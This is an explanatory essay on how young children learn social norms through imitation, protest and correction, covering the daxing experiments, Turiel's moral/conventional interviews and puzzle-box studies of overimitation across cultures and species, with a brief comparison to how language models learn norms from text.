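# How children learn social norms by imitating and correcting others, compared with how language models learn norms from text

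## What a social norm is and how a child's grasp of one is measured

A social norm is a shared standard for how people in a group ought to act in a given kind of situation. Some norms forbid theft or breaking promises. Others govern how close to stand to someone during a conversation and how loudly to talk (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). Children pick up many of these standards without deliberate teaching, by watching people, copying them, correcting them, and being corrected. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn about norms mostly from text. Comparing the two requires a clear definition of a norm and a way to tell whether a small child has grasped one.

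*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) used a made-up game to study German-speaking two- and three-year-olds. In the game, a child watches an adult fit a stick into a small piece of wood to make a sort of bat, then use it to push a building block across a Styrofoam board until the block drops into a gutter at the end. The adult calls this "daxing". She also tips up the board so that the block slides into the gutter by itself, and treats that as a mistake. After the child has had a turn, a hand puppet named Max announces that he is going to dax, and tips up the board. "No!" says the child. "It does not go like this!" Objections this explicit came mainly from the three-year-olds.

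In *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) find four features in every social norm: it sets a standard of correctness, has a force of its own, applies with some generality, and holds relative to a context. These features are the basis for interpreting the child's remark as one about a norm, though she might just be bossy.

Max gets the block into the gutter, so the child can't be faulting him for failing. She is judging him against a standard of correctness, the way daxing is done, and his move doesn't match it. Standards in a looser sense apply to many things. A heart can pump blood well or badly, to use an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but nobody blames a heart for pumping badly. Social norms are standards that people share and can enforce on each other.

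Force is harder to define. A norm, unlike the law of gravity, only makes sense where people are able to break it, and nothing physical stops Max from tipping the board. A norm influences people by giving them a reason to act one way rather than another, and a reason to object when someone else doesn't. The child objects to Max's mistake even though she is a third party, an onlooker whom the violation does not affect.

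Schmidt and Rakoczy deny that this force comes down to coercion, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes norms as showing up in regular behaviour that social pressure and sanctions keep in place. A sanction is any response that makes a violation unpleasant or disadvantageous, from a frown to exclusion, so the child's "No!" is a small sanction. The first account is probably about what a norm is to a person who accepts it, and the second about why a community goes on having it.

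A norm also applies to everyone within its scope, however small or large that scope is. After an adult daxes with the bat and the child copies the action, the child expects the same of a puppet that wasn't there for the demonstration. Preferences are different, since a child who likes strawberry ice cream doesn't object when a friend orders chocolate.

The rule also applies only within the game. In another version of the experiment, Max said he would rather build with the blocks than dax, and three-year-olds hardly objected to an act that they corrected when he had said he was playing. Adults treat sports the same way. Using a hand is fine in handball and a foul in soccer, which doesn't conflict with generality because the soccer rule covers only people who are playing soccer.

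*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studies of them offer limited evidence about how children come to have norms. The objection has some merit. Daxing would not exist without its rules, whereas people stood near each other and talked long before anyone had views about the proper distance. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) doubt a good deal about these experiments but don't go that far, because children who step in to stop Max seem to enforce the rule as well as know it. That seems a fair reply on whether children treat game rules as binding, but no single game can show whether they think of other norms in the same way.

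### What people do and what they ought to do

The word "norm" also has a statistical sense, which often causes confusion. If most people in a town go to the bakery on Saturday mornings, going to the bakery is the norm there in this sense, but someone who stays in bed has done nothing wrong. A descriptive expectation is a belief about what people will do, while a normative expectation is a belief about what they ought to do. A person can keep a normative expectation even when others don't meet it.

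Schmidt and Rakoczy compare descriptive expectations to weather forecasts. If it rains on a day forecast to be dry, the forecast was wrong. If a man walks to the front of a queue, the people waiting blame him and still think he should have waited. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". A forecast has to fit the world, while the world is also supposed to fit a normative expectation.

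If the child watching Max had only a descriptive expectation, she would be surprised when he tipped the board. She might stare or laugh, and she would learn that daxing sometimes goes this way too. If her expectation were normative, she would tell him off. But surprise and disapproval can look very much alike, particularly in a child who can't talk yet, which is much of why a grasp of norms is hard to measure.

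Children may not clearly distinguish what is forbidden from what is impossible. Rakoczy and colleagues cite interviews in which five-year-olds knew that a person could break the rule against bathing in clothes but not the law of nature that keeps humans from flying. Younger children have trouble with harder cases. Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, describe an experiment by Shtulman and Phillips in which preschoolers judged physically unlikely events to be immoral and immoral behaviour to be impossible. So when a four-year-old says "you can't do that", it isn't always clear whether the child means that the thing is forbidden or that it won't happen.

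### Conventional and moral norms

Conventional norms, such as greetings, dress codes and the rule for daxing, are arbitrary. If the adult had called tipping the board "daxing" and treated using the bat as the mistake, Max would have been right. Moral norms concern harm, rights or fairness, and people usually take them to apply beyond their own group.

From the 1970s on, the psychologist Elliot Turiel tested whether young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test. An interviewer tells a child a short story about something familiar, such as one child pushing another off a swing, or a child wearing pajamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong. If the child says yes, the interviewer changes the circumstances. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) gives a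 sample question that begins "What if the teacher said there is no rule in this school" about such acts, and asks whether the act would then be right. The interviewer also asks whether the act would be wrong at another school or in another country, and why it is wrong.

A child who says that pushing is wrong whatever the teacher says, and wrong in other countries too, is treating the rule against it as moral. A child who says that wearing pajamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with other customs, is treating that rule as a convention. Children also explain the two rules differently. They say pushing is wrong because it harms the victim, and wearing pajamas is wrong because of custom, the teacher's orders or the likelihood of punishment.

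In many studies up to the mid-1980s, the answers overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions. Most children gave different patterns of answers for the two kinds of transgression by their fourth birthday, often earlier. This was strong evidence against the view of Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, that until about age six children understand "wrong" as little more than "likely to get punished".

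However, the studies used cases that the experimenters already considered plainly moral or plainly conventional. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that Turiel's definition of morality, built on harm, injustice and rights, fits Western participants better than others, because people elsewhere treat a much wider range of transgressions as moral. There is also a philosophical worry that this pattern of answers may not identify moral judgments, since decades of work on defining morality have not come close to a consensus. The test is still quite good at measuring whether a child thinks a rule depends on someone's authority and whether the child thinks it applies outside school.

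An adult answering Turiel's questions would presumably group daxing with the pajamas, but a three-year-old might not. Rakoczy and colleagues raise the possibility that young children understand that daxing has a right way before they understand that the right way could have been different.

### Four ways to find out

For a study he published in 1932, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched children play marbles and compared what they did with the rules of the game. Observing play this way needs no cooperation from the children, and they are doing something they care about. But a child can act in line with a rule without following it. Schmidt and Rakoczy ask the reader to imagine a toddler who moves a pawn one square forward on a board, which is a legal move in chess even though the toddler isn't playing chess.

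The toddler's move accords with a rule. To follow the rule, the toddler would have to make the move because of it, with some sense that other moves were wrong. Anyone who successfully follows a norm acts in accordance with it, but so do people who act by accident, from habit, because they like that particular move, or by copying whoever went before. Behaviour that merely accords with a norm is therefore weaker evidence that a child grasps it. A long run of legal moves would rule out accident but not habit or copying. Imitation studies have the same weakness, since a child can copy what people usually do with an object without any idea that there is a right and a wrong way to use it.

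Piaget therefore also asked children about the rules of marbles. Younger children told him that adults, or God, had made the rules and that it would be wrong to change them, and he concluded that small children see rules as commands from authority. Later interviews suggest a more complicated picture than simple deference to adults. In a 2017 experiment that Paulus and Schmidt summarise, Zhao and Kushnir presented four- to seven-year-olds with children playing a game together. If one person had made the rules, participants said that only this person could change them, whether that person was an adult or a child. If the whole group had agreed on the rules, the younger participants thought that any member could change them and the older ones thought that none could.

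The youngest children can't yet follow interview questions. Even a child who talks well may stumble on a question like whether cows could have been called horses, because it requires reasoning about how things might have been, so a researcher can learn little about the child's grasp of norms from a wrong answer. An interviewer who asks whether hitting is okay can find out whether the child knows a common norm, but the child could know it and still feel no motivation to follow it.

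Spontaneous protest comes closer to measuring the force a norm has for a child. Someone breaks a rule in front of the child, and the researchers watch, without asking her anything, for whether she objects or corrects the act in words or gestures. Schmidt and Rakoczy regard an unprompted intervention as very good evidence that a child understands a norm, but they draw no conclusion from silence, since a silent child may be shy or may not care. Shyness does seem to matter, because children who seldom corrected Max's mistakes in the warm-up tasks also tended to protest less in the main ones.

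What the child says matters too. "Take the stick!" could express a simple preference, so researchers compare it with what children say when the same act breaks no rule. Brandl and colleagues argue that even a child who says "It does not go like this!" may be siding with the adult whom Max has disobeyed, helping a puppet who seems unable to do the thing properly, or reacting to the mismatch between what Max announced and what he did. They conclude that protest alone isn't enough to show a grasp of norms. That seems right for a single scene like the one with Max, but the worry is weaker across many studies with different set-ups, several of which found protest without such a mismatch. Combining methods also helps. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* reports a study that tracked both judgments and protest in children from two and a half to three and a half, and found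 distinct developmental paths for moral and conventional norms.

Infants can't answer questions or argue with a puppet, so researchers measure how long they look at a scene, which of two characters they reach for, or how far their pupils widen. On their own, these measures can't separate descriptive from normative expectations. An infant who looks longer when someone hands out toys unequally may only be seeing something unexpected, and one who reaches for a helpful puppet over an unhelpful one may only like it more. Schmidt and Rakoczy accept such findings only as evidence about possible precursors of norm understanding.

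### The comparison with language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with examples, ratings or rewards. The collection contains many norms, because people write down rules, break them in stories and argue about them. But an error in pretraining is a wrong prediction about the next piece of text, and nobody objects that daxing doesn't go like this. Post-training is closer to correction, although rating an answer is still quite different from objecting as a fellow player. As with the toddler and the pawn, a model can produce text that accords with a norm for many different reasons. The comparison is therefore about what a learner gets from watching people, and from their corrections, that it does not get from reading.

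## Overimitation: when children copy steps that do nothing

A child who copies the way an adult turns a key may only want the door open, so copying alone is weak evidence that the child is learning a norm. Some copying is harder to explain as a way to get a result. Suppose an adult taps the lid of a clear plastic box twice with one finger, then lifts the lid and takes out a toy duck. Anyone watching can see that the tapping does nothing, but many children tap the lid anyway before they open the box.

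Psychologists call this overimitation. *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines it as copying actions that a person can perceive to be unnecessary for the goal of the sequence. This definition leaves out cases where a child can't tell whether an action is necessary. For example, if an adult presses a button on a closed machine and then opens a drawer, the button may have released the drawer, so pressing it too is a good way for the child to learn how the machine works.

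Emulation means getting the same result without copying the method. A child who emulated the adult with the duck would just lift the lid. In ordinary imitation, the child copies the method too, and the method usually helps produce the result, even if it is odd. In some experiments, infants watch an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead, and some then use their own foreheads. Using their hands would be easier, but a forehead does switch on the lamp, so this isn't overimitation in the strict sense.

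Critics of the term "overimitation" object that it can suggest children do more than the adult did. Children do more than the goal requires, and what it requires depends on what the goal is. The tapping is wasted effort if the goal is just to get the duck, but it is part of the task if the child thinks the goal is to do it the way the adult did.

### The puzzle-box task

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested both species with a puzzle box, and most later studies have used something similar. The box has one hole in the top, under a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. The front hole opens into a sloping tube with a reward at the bottom. A barrier inside the box keeps anything that goes in the top hole from reaching the tube.

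An adult demonstrates in two stages, and only the second helps to get the reward. In the first, she strikes the end of the bolt three times with a metal rod, pushes or drags the bolt out of the way, and puts the rod into the top hole, where it hits the barrier. In the second, she opens the door, slides the rod into the front hole and draws out the reward.

Horner and Whiten made an opaque and a clear version of the box. Watchers couldn't tell whether the actions at the top of the opaque box had a hidden effect, but they could see the rod hit the barrier in the clear one. The tube was opaque in both, so nobody could see the reward and go straight for it.

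The twelve chimpanzees, two to six years old, lived at a sanctuary on an island in Lake Victoria. Each watched three demonstrations before its first try and one more before each of the next two, and later did the same with the other box. Horner and Whiten calculated the share of each animal's rod insertions that went into the top hole, so an animal that used both holes equally would score 50 percent. The six that started with the opaque box had a median of 59 percent, which fell to 6 percent when they moved on to the clear box. The six that started with the clear box had a median of zero, which rose only to about 8 percent with the opaque box, apparently because they had already learned that the top hole didn't matter.

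In follow-up tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, and a box with no barrier in front of the food over one with a barrier. So they probably skipped the top hole because they understood that the rod couldn't reach the food from there.

The sixteen children, aged three and four, came from nurseries in St Andrews and Dundee. Those who started with the opaque box had a median of 71 percent with it and then 80 percent with the clear box. Those who started with the clear box had a median of 75 percent with it and then 80 percent with the opaque box. None of these differences was statistically significant, so seeing the barrier had no detectable effect on the children, although other studies suggest that children of this age know enough about cause and effect to tell that the rod was having no effect. They also almost always moved the bolt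 and the door the same way the adult had.

In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and they were eager to show her how well they could do it. So in the main experiment, she told each child to do whatever was necessary to get the sticker, said she wouldn't be able to see, and left the room. The children still copied her, which makes it less likely that they were performing for her. But a child who already thought the game was about copying may have kept copying even when alone.

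Later work with other apes has given similar results. Hoehl and colleagues cite Clay and Tennie's comparison of children and bonobos as consistent with the chimpanzee findings, and researchers haven't found overimitation in orangutans either. A 2023 review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, concludes that there is still no evidence that apes copy steps they can see are irrelevant. It is less clear whether humans are the only animals that overimitate. *I wanna be like you* (2025), a study of toddlers, describes overimitation as seemingly unique to humans, but cites Allen and Andrews's 2024 review of work on other species as a reason for caution.

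### Copying in spite of training

The children in Scotland may never have considered which steps were useful. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children to consider this before testing them. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar containers in front of 63 children aged three to five, usually adding a useless step. For example, he tapped the side of a jar with a feather before unscrewing its lid. He asked the children which actions he had to do and which were just silly, praised right answers, and corrected wrong ones on all but the last two containers.

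Then he brought out an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object with a toy turtle inside. He got the turtle out with another mixture of useful and useless steps and put everything back. He told the child to get the turtle out any way they liked, then left the room.

The children still copied the useless steps. Another 62 children had the same training but never saw him open the new objects, and few of them touched the useless parts. The odds of using a useless part were at least five times as high among children who had watched him as among those who hadn't on every object, and 147 times as high on one. Children who did best in the training copied as much as the rest.

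The experimenter then told each child that the study was over and gave them a prize. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked the child to check whether the turtles were back in place for the next participant. The children's copying fell significantly on only one of the three objects, and even there they used the useless part about four times as often as children who hadn't seen the demonstration. Another 29 children heard in advance that he might do something "silly and extra" and that they should leave it out. Their copying wasn't significantly lower either, though with so few children a modest drop would be easy to miss.

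Separating the two halves of an object did stop the copying. The experimenter did something useless to one half, then got the turtle out of the other. When a connector joined the halves, many children copied the useless step, but when the halves stood apart, children who had watched him were not detectably more likely to do it than children who hadn't. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children come to believe the useless steps are necessary, unless that would require one thing to affect another without touching it. The main rival explanations are that children copy to connect with the demonstrator, or that they think he is showing them the proper way to do the task.

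Some children copy useless steps even after getting the reward without them. Speidel and colleagues (2020) showed preschoolers a video of an efficient, two-step way to open a puzzle box, and the children copied it. They then watched a second video that added useless steps, and copied those too. *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children and the Origins of Human Cultural Cognition* (Nielsen and Tomaselli, 2010) reports an even clearer case from South Africa. Ten children had worked out by trial and error how to open three different boxes by hand. They then watched an adult open the same boxes with a stick or a mallet, after making needless movements such as circling the stick on top of the box. All ten then copied both the needless movements and the use of the tool on every box.

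### From toddlers to adults

Very young children overimitate much less. For *I wanna be like you*, researchers at Concordia University in Montreal tested 16- to 21-month-olds with three boxes, each of which took two useful steps to open. An adult demonstrated these steps and added a useless one, such as lifting the box. On average, the toddlers copied the useless step on 16 percent of the boxes, and about 41 percent of the toddlers copied it at least once. They copied 89 percent of the useful steps, so they can't have missed much of the demonstration.

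Copying rates vary in other toddler studies. The Montreal paper cites an experiment in which 23- and 30-month-olds copied 16 and 18 percent of the useless steps, and another in which 19-month-olds copied 57 percent. The second used simpler sequences, so low rates in toddlers may be partly due to the difficulty of keeping a longer sequence in mind.

Speidel and colleagues found that copying became more common between the ages of two and a half and five. But three- and four-year-olds scored similarly on Horner and Whiten's boxes, and age made no difference in Lyons and colleagues' experiments. Children in both of these studies were already copying a great deal, which may have left little room for an increase.

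The box with the duck comes from *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014), in which Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton tested 94 children aged five to eight. They used simple, familiar objects with no puzzling mechanisms and told the children to be as quick as they could. Even so, 62 percent copied at least one useless step, and older children copied more than younger ones. Out of five useless steps, children copied an average of 2.9 after a live demonstration and 1.2 after a video. They generally rated the useless steps as sillier than the useful ones, so most could evidently tell the two apart.

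A 2012 paper, *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, reports that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues put a puzzle box in Edinburgh Zoo and presented it as something for visitors to try. When a visitor came near, a team member posing as another visitor used both useful and useless steps to get a reward out of it. Most of the children who watched, and most of the adults, included every useless step when they took their turn. Nobody had asked them to copy anything, and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

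Even at school age, though, many children don't overimitate. In *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017), only about a third of 208 French and Serbian children aged five to twelve copied a useless step. Boys did so more than girls, a difference that neither Horner and Whiten nor Marsh and colleagues found.

### Across cultures

Most early studies tested children in Western towns and cities, where parents often show children how to use things. These children might copy everything because they have learned to treat a demonstration as a lesson. Nielsen and Tomaselli therefore compared children in Brisbane with children from two Bushman communities in the Kalahari, where adults give little direct instruction and expect children to learn mostly by watching. They predicted that the Bushman children would copy less.

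The prediction failed. Among the 16 children who saw demonstrations, those in the Kalahari copied the useless step on an average of 2.9 boxes out of three, and those in Brisbane on 2.5. Another 16 children got the boxes without a demonstration and almost never did anything similar. Groups this small could hide a moderate difference between the two cultures, but probably not a large one. Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues later tested larger groups of three- to six-year-olds in urban Australian, Bushman and Aboriginal communities (*Where Culture Takes Hold*). A 2017 review, *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, summarises this line of work as finding the same rates of overimitation among hunter-gatherer children as in Brisbane.

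The boxes in the 2010 study were opaque, so some of the copying may not count as overimitation under the strict definition. The ten children who had already opened the boxes by hand are better evidence. They lived in a settlement outside Kimberley, and their families had moved there from Angola and Namibia.

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that every non-Western group in the earlier studies had a long history of close contact with Western cultures. They tested the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the rainforest of the Central African Republic, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. According to the 2017 review, Aka children aged four to seven overimitated far less than Ngandu children of the same age, and also less than Aka adults. The adults' higher rate suggests that the tendency is not absent among the Aka but develops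 later or needs more experience. But the adults also grew up in an earlier period, and a single round of tests can't separate the effect of age from the effect of growing up at a different time.

Stengelin and colleagues tested 125 children aged three to eight from two rural groups in Namibia, the Haiǁom and the Ovambo, and from a German city. *I wanna be like you* cites their finding that children across the cultural groups copied more when the demonstrator stayed in the room. It also describes cultural differences in the amount of overimitation as slight, which doesn't fit the Aka result very well. Children in all these societies probably overimitate to some extent, but the rates are much harder to interpret because they depend on how researchers run the test as well as on who takes it.

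### What the puzzle box leaves unmeasured

Marin, Richert and Fong examine that dependence in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, published in October 2026. Their first concern is that nearly all these puzzle-box tasks end with a visible result, usually something to take out and hold, while many customs do not. Nahua children, for example, help to bake bread for the Day of the Dead as an offering to welcome the spirits of their ancestors. Nobody can see whether the spirits come, so nobody can identify a step in the baking that visibly does nothing towards that end. The strict definition of overimitation hardly applies to such a ritual, so the puzzle box is an indirect guide to how children learn one.

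Scoring is another difficulty, because many studies record only whether a child performed the useless step. A child who taps once gets the same mark as one who taps three times, as the adult did. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration, and a yes/no score would not distinguish that child from one who twisted it once. Such details are essential to many customs. The right depth for a bow in Japan depends on the occasion and the person, and some prayers require a set number of repetitions in a set order.

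Scoring can strongly affect how much copying a study finds, as it did with the toddlers in Montreal. When the researchers also counted useless steps that came late or in a slightly different form, the share of toddlers who copied at least once rose from 41 to 71 percent. In the main analysis, they had also excluded the 8 percent who copied the useless step on one particular box, treating them as statistical outliers.

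Marin and colleagues also question the usual choice of demonstrator, an adult the child has never met. Outside the laboratory, children learn from parents, grandparents, and older siblings. Some studies have found that children copy familiar people more, while others have found more copying of strangers, or even of puppets and robots. In Nielsen and Tomaselli's South African group, children copied local and visiting demonstrators alike. The number of demonstrators may not matter much either. In *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025) found similar rates of copying among 101 children aged three to six whether they had watched one person or two people acting together.

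Bach and Pauen (2026), whose study Marin and colleagues cite, compared how children copy parents at home with how they copy experimenters in the laboratory, and looked at how copying changes between the ages of four and seven. Copying a parent at home is much closer to the way children ordinarily learn. But home and laboratory differ in more than the demonstrator, so a gap in copying wouldn't by itself show that children care who demonstrates. The experimenter may also be somewhat familiar by the time the test begins, since experimenters often play or chat with the child first, and published papers rarely describe how.

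Rewards could also increase copying. A child who wants the sticker but isn't sure what earns it has good reason to copy every step. Children also ask questions and make remarks during the task, and some try to correct the demonstrator. Researchers usually have a stock answer to questions, such as "do it however you want", but seldom report what else the children said or how they replied to it. This omission matters for research on norms because a child who corrects the demonstrator may be treating the task as having a right way to do it.

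Even so, watching a demonstration makes children perform steps they would otherwise almost never perform. Within a study, the children who watched and those who didn't had the same boxes, prizes and scoring. Marin and colleagues accept that letting children explore a box beforehand doesn't get rid of overimitation, and visitors to Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger without any warm-up or instructions. The contrast with chimpanzees also holds up fairly well, because Horner and Whiten gave both species nearly the same test, although the chimpanzees were watching a member of another species.

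Comparisons of rates between studies are much weaker evidence. Toddlers in Montreal copied the useless step on 16 percent of boxes and Bushman children on 96 percent, but the boxes, the scoring and the children's ages all differed, so we can't attribute the gap to culture or age alone. The difference between Aka and Ngandu children is more trustworthy because it comes from one study that used one task. Still, the two groups may have differed in how strange they found the demonstrator or how much they wanted the reward.

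## Why children overimitate: three explanations and their tests

When a child copies an adult by tapping a box before opening it, the child may believe that tapping helps open it, may want to connect with the adult, or may think that this is the proper way to open the box. The child has learned a norm only in the third case.

### The three explanations

The causal account holds that children overimitate because they misunderstand how an object works. Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011) defend this account in *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*. A small child can't see why an adult pushes down on the cap of a medicine bottle while twisting it, but the adult is doing it on purpose and presumably has a reason. A child who treats every deliberate action on an object as necessary will therefore usually be right. Lyons and colleagues propose that children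 do this automatically, through a process they call "automatic causal encoding". When an adult deliberately does something useless, the same process leads the child to believe, wrongly, that the action is necessary. If the process is automatic, a warning about silly actions won't stop it, which would explain why training children to spot such actions made so little difference in the earlier experiments.

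Whiten and colleagues describe a looser version, "copy all, refine later". Children copy everything at first, assuming that each step does something, and drop the useless steps as they gain experience.

On the affiliative account, children copy an adult's pointless movements for social reasons, not because they are confused about the box. In *The Social Side of Imitation*, Over and Carpenter trace much of children's copying to the need to belong to a group. People tend to like others who resemble them, so a child who copies an adult is in effect telling her "I am like you", whether or not the child is aware of it.

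On the normative account, the child also knows that tapping doesn't open the box, but sees it as part of a larger activity. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, compare this with soccer. Carrying the ball over the goal line would be easier than kicking it, but it wouldn't count as a goal. If tapping belongs to the activity in the same way, a child who taps is doing only what the activity requires.

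### Why copying alone can't decide

A confused child, a friendly child and a rule-following child all tap the box, so you can't tell them apart by counting taps. Changing the situation to see whether copying rises or falls often doesn't help much either. In *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition*, Flynn and Smith (2012) found that adults overimitated even when they were racing the clock for money, but fewer than half did so when they believed the demonstrator was just another participant. Perhaps they doubted that another participant knew how the box worked, cared less about pleasing a fellow participant, or didn't think a fellow participant could show them the proper way to do it. Hoehl and colleagues add that participants in this research couldn't tell that the extra actions were useless, so some may have been learning how to use the box.

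Researchers can test the three explanations against each other by having someone else skip the useless step, because each predicts a different reaction from the child. Suppose a puppet opens the box without tapping. A child who believes that tapping is necessary might warn the puppet beforehand that it will fail, but has no reason to complain once the box is open. A child who taps to be like the adult has no obvious reason to care what the puppet does. A child who sees tapping as part of the activity might still object after the box is open, because the puppet left something out.

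Another such situation is when the useless step does some damage. A child who thinks the step is necessary has to choose between avoiding the damage and getting the reward, but a child who knows it's unnecessary can skip it and still get the reward.

### Do children think the useless step works?

The causal account has stronger support than its critics sometimes allow. In the 2011 experiments, Lyons and colleagues put children under time pressure and in competition, so every useless step made losing more likely, but the children still copied at high rates. They were also sensitive to whether the adult had acted on purpose, as we would expect if the process exists to pick up what a knowledgeable person is doing.

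Whiten and colleagues make a related argument from a study at Edinburgh Zoo, where visitors copied how a stranger used a puzzle box, even though the stranger wasn't interacting with them. Social explanations don't fit this very well, because the visitors had little reason to please or impress the stranger. Adults copied too, so the tendency can't just come from young children's inexperience with objects.

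What children copy also depends on clues about how things work. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) reports that children copied a useless step more often when the adult used the same tool for the useless step and the useful one. Children seem to have carried over their confidence in the tool from one step to the other. They also copied more after failing at a task themselves, perhaps because failing made them trust their own judgment less.

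This belief need not form automatically. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, treat the child as reasoning from evidence. Preschoolers watched an adult perform several sequences of actions on a toy, and some of the sequences produced an effect. When the pattern suggested that only the last part of a sequence mattered, children sometimes performed just that part, although they had never seen it done on its own. They were more likely to copy the whole sequence when the adult presented herself as a teacher who knew the toy than when she seemed new to it.

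Buchsbaum and colleagues model this with Bayes' rule, which updates the odds on a belief by multiplying them by how much more likely the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a child starts with even odds that tapping the box matters. An adult who is new to the box is equally likely to tap it either way, so her tapping is no evidence. An adult who knows the box would certainly tap it if tapping mattered, but might do so only one time in five if it didn't. Her tap is therefore five times as likely if tapping matters, which moves the odds from even to five to one, or a probability of about 83 percent. So a child could reasonably conclude that a pointless-looking step does something when the adult performing it knows the box.

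The main difficulty for the causal account is that children don't talk as if they believe the useless step is necessary. In *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning*, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked five-year-olds which actions they had to perform to get the result. Most didn't mention the useless step, but most did mention a comparable step that was necessary. They could usually explain what the necessary step was for, but were unsure what the useless one was for.

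Small children can't always put their beliefs into words, but these children could explain the necessary step, so that difficulty probably doesn't account for their poor explanations of the useless one. Marsh and colleagues found something similar in school-age children. Those who copied a useless step rated it as sillier than those who left it out did, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if they had copied it out of confusion.

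Kenward and colleagues also found that four-year-olds usually left out the useless step if an adult had already done it for them. So the children weren't performing it merely out of habit whenever they saw the apparatus. But this finding doesn't favour the normative account over the causal one. Whether children believe the step makes the apparatus work or believe a rule requires it, they could see no need to repeat it once an adult has done it.

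### Are they trying to be like the adult?

The best evidence for the affiliative account comes from experiments that change the social situation but keep the object the same. Over and Carpenter showed children videos in which a group of shapes excluded another shape. Afterwards, these children copied an adult more faithfully than children who hadn't seen anyone left out. The videos contained no information about the object or the right way to use it, so a wish to be accepted is the natural explanation. In another study, five-year-olds took care that the demonstrator could see them copying.

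An audience also affects what children copy. Nielsen and Blank (2011) had one adult open a box with a useless step and another open it without one. Children copied the useless step more when the adult who had performed it was with them than when the other adult was. All the children had seen both methods, so they knew the short one worked. Over and Carpenter also cite an experiment by Haun and Tomasello in which four-year-olds heard other children give an obviously wrong answer. The four-year-olds went along with it on about 40 percent of trials when they answered in public and almost never when they answered in private. This shows how readily children of this age will do something in front of others that they know is wrong, although it isn't an example of overimitation.

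But children also copy when nobody they might want to please is watching, as they did after Horner and Whiten's experimenter left the room. Stengelin and colleagues found that children copy more when the demonstrator stays, which suggests that affiliation adds to an existing tendency to copy.

Children will also copy somebody they have reason to dislike. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) let 89 preschoolers watch one character wrong another and a third help the victim. Either the wrongdoer or the helper then showed the children an inefficient way to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The children copied the wrongdoer's useless actions as much as the helper's, which would be unexpected if children copy to bond.

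The other character then demonstrated an efficient way to open the same box. Children in both groups copied the useless actions less after this, but they kept copying more if the helper had been the one who showed them. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children start by copying whatever they see and consider whom to side with only when they know there is a choice. This would explain why social effects were strong in Nielsen and Blank's experiment, where children knew both methods, and weak at the zoo, where they had seen only one.

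### When a puppet skips the step

A 2013 study by Keupp and colleagues centered on a puppet that left out a useless step in a game. They tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds with three games. In one, the adult turned the hand of a clock on a separate box, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. The clock wasn't connected to the slope, so turning its hand was the useless step.

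All the children saw the adult perform the same actions, but she introduced the actions in one of two ways. For half the children, she emphasised the method. She first showed them how the bell rang, then said she was going to show them something else, "daxing", and performed the whole sequence. For the other half, she emphasised the goal, saying only that she was going to ring the bells. Each child then had a turn while the adult was busy writing.

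Next the puppet came back and played twice, once with the useless step and once without it. The bell rang both times. After each turn, the adult asked the child whether the puppet had done it correctly, and then the child played again.

Children copied about the same amount whichever way the adult introduced the game. Every child copied a useless step at least once in the first round, and all but one did in the second. The children objected clearly on 29 percent of the puppet's turns without the useless step, and hardly ever when the puppet included it. About half of the children objected at least once. Unlike copying, objections were more common after the demonstration that emphasised the method, even when Keupp and colleagues counted only those made after the bell had rung.

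This is hard to reconcile with the causal account, since the children had just heard the bell ring without anyone turning the clock hand. Its defenders could reply that a child might think turning the hand only makes success more likely, so one success without it wouldn't prove much. Copying did fall somewhat on the second round, so a few children may have learned something from the puppet. But if a child thought turning the hand only improved the chances, it would be odd to tell a puppet that had just rung the bell that it had done it wrong. The high rate of copying is also a problem for Lyons and colleagues because their own earlier results suggested that copying stops when the useless action involves a separate object.

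The affiliative account explains why children copy an adult but not why they object when others don't. Its defenders could add that children think everyone should try to be like the adult. Keupp and colleagues call this addition ad hoc. It also removes most of the difference between the affiliative and normative accounts, because a child who thinks everyone should act like the adult already holds a normative expectation.

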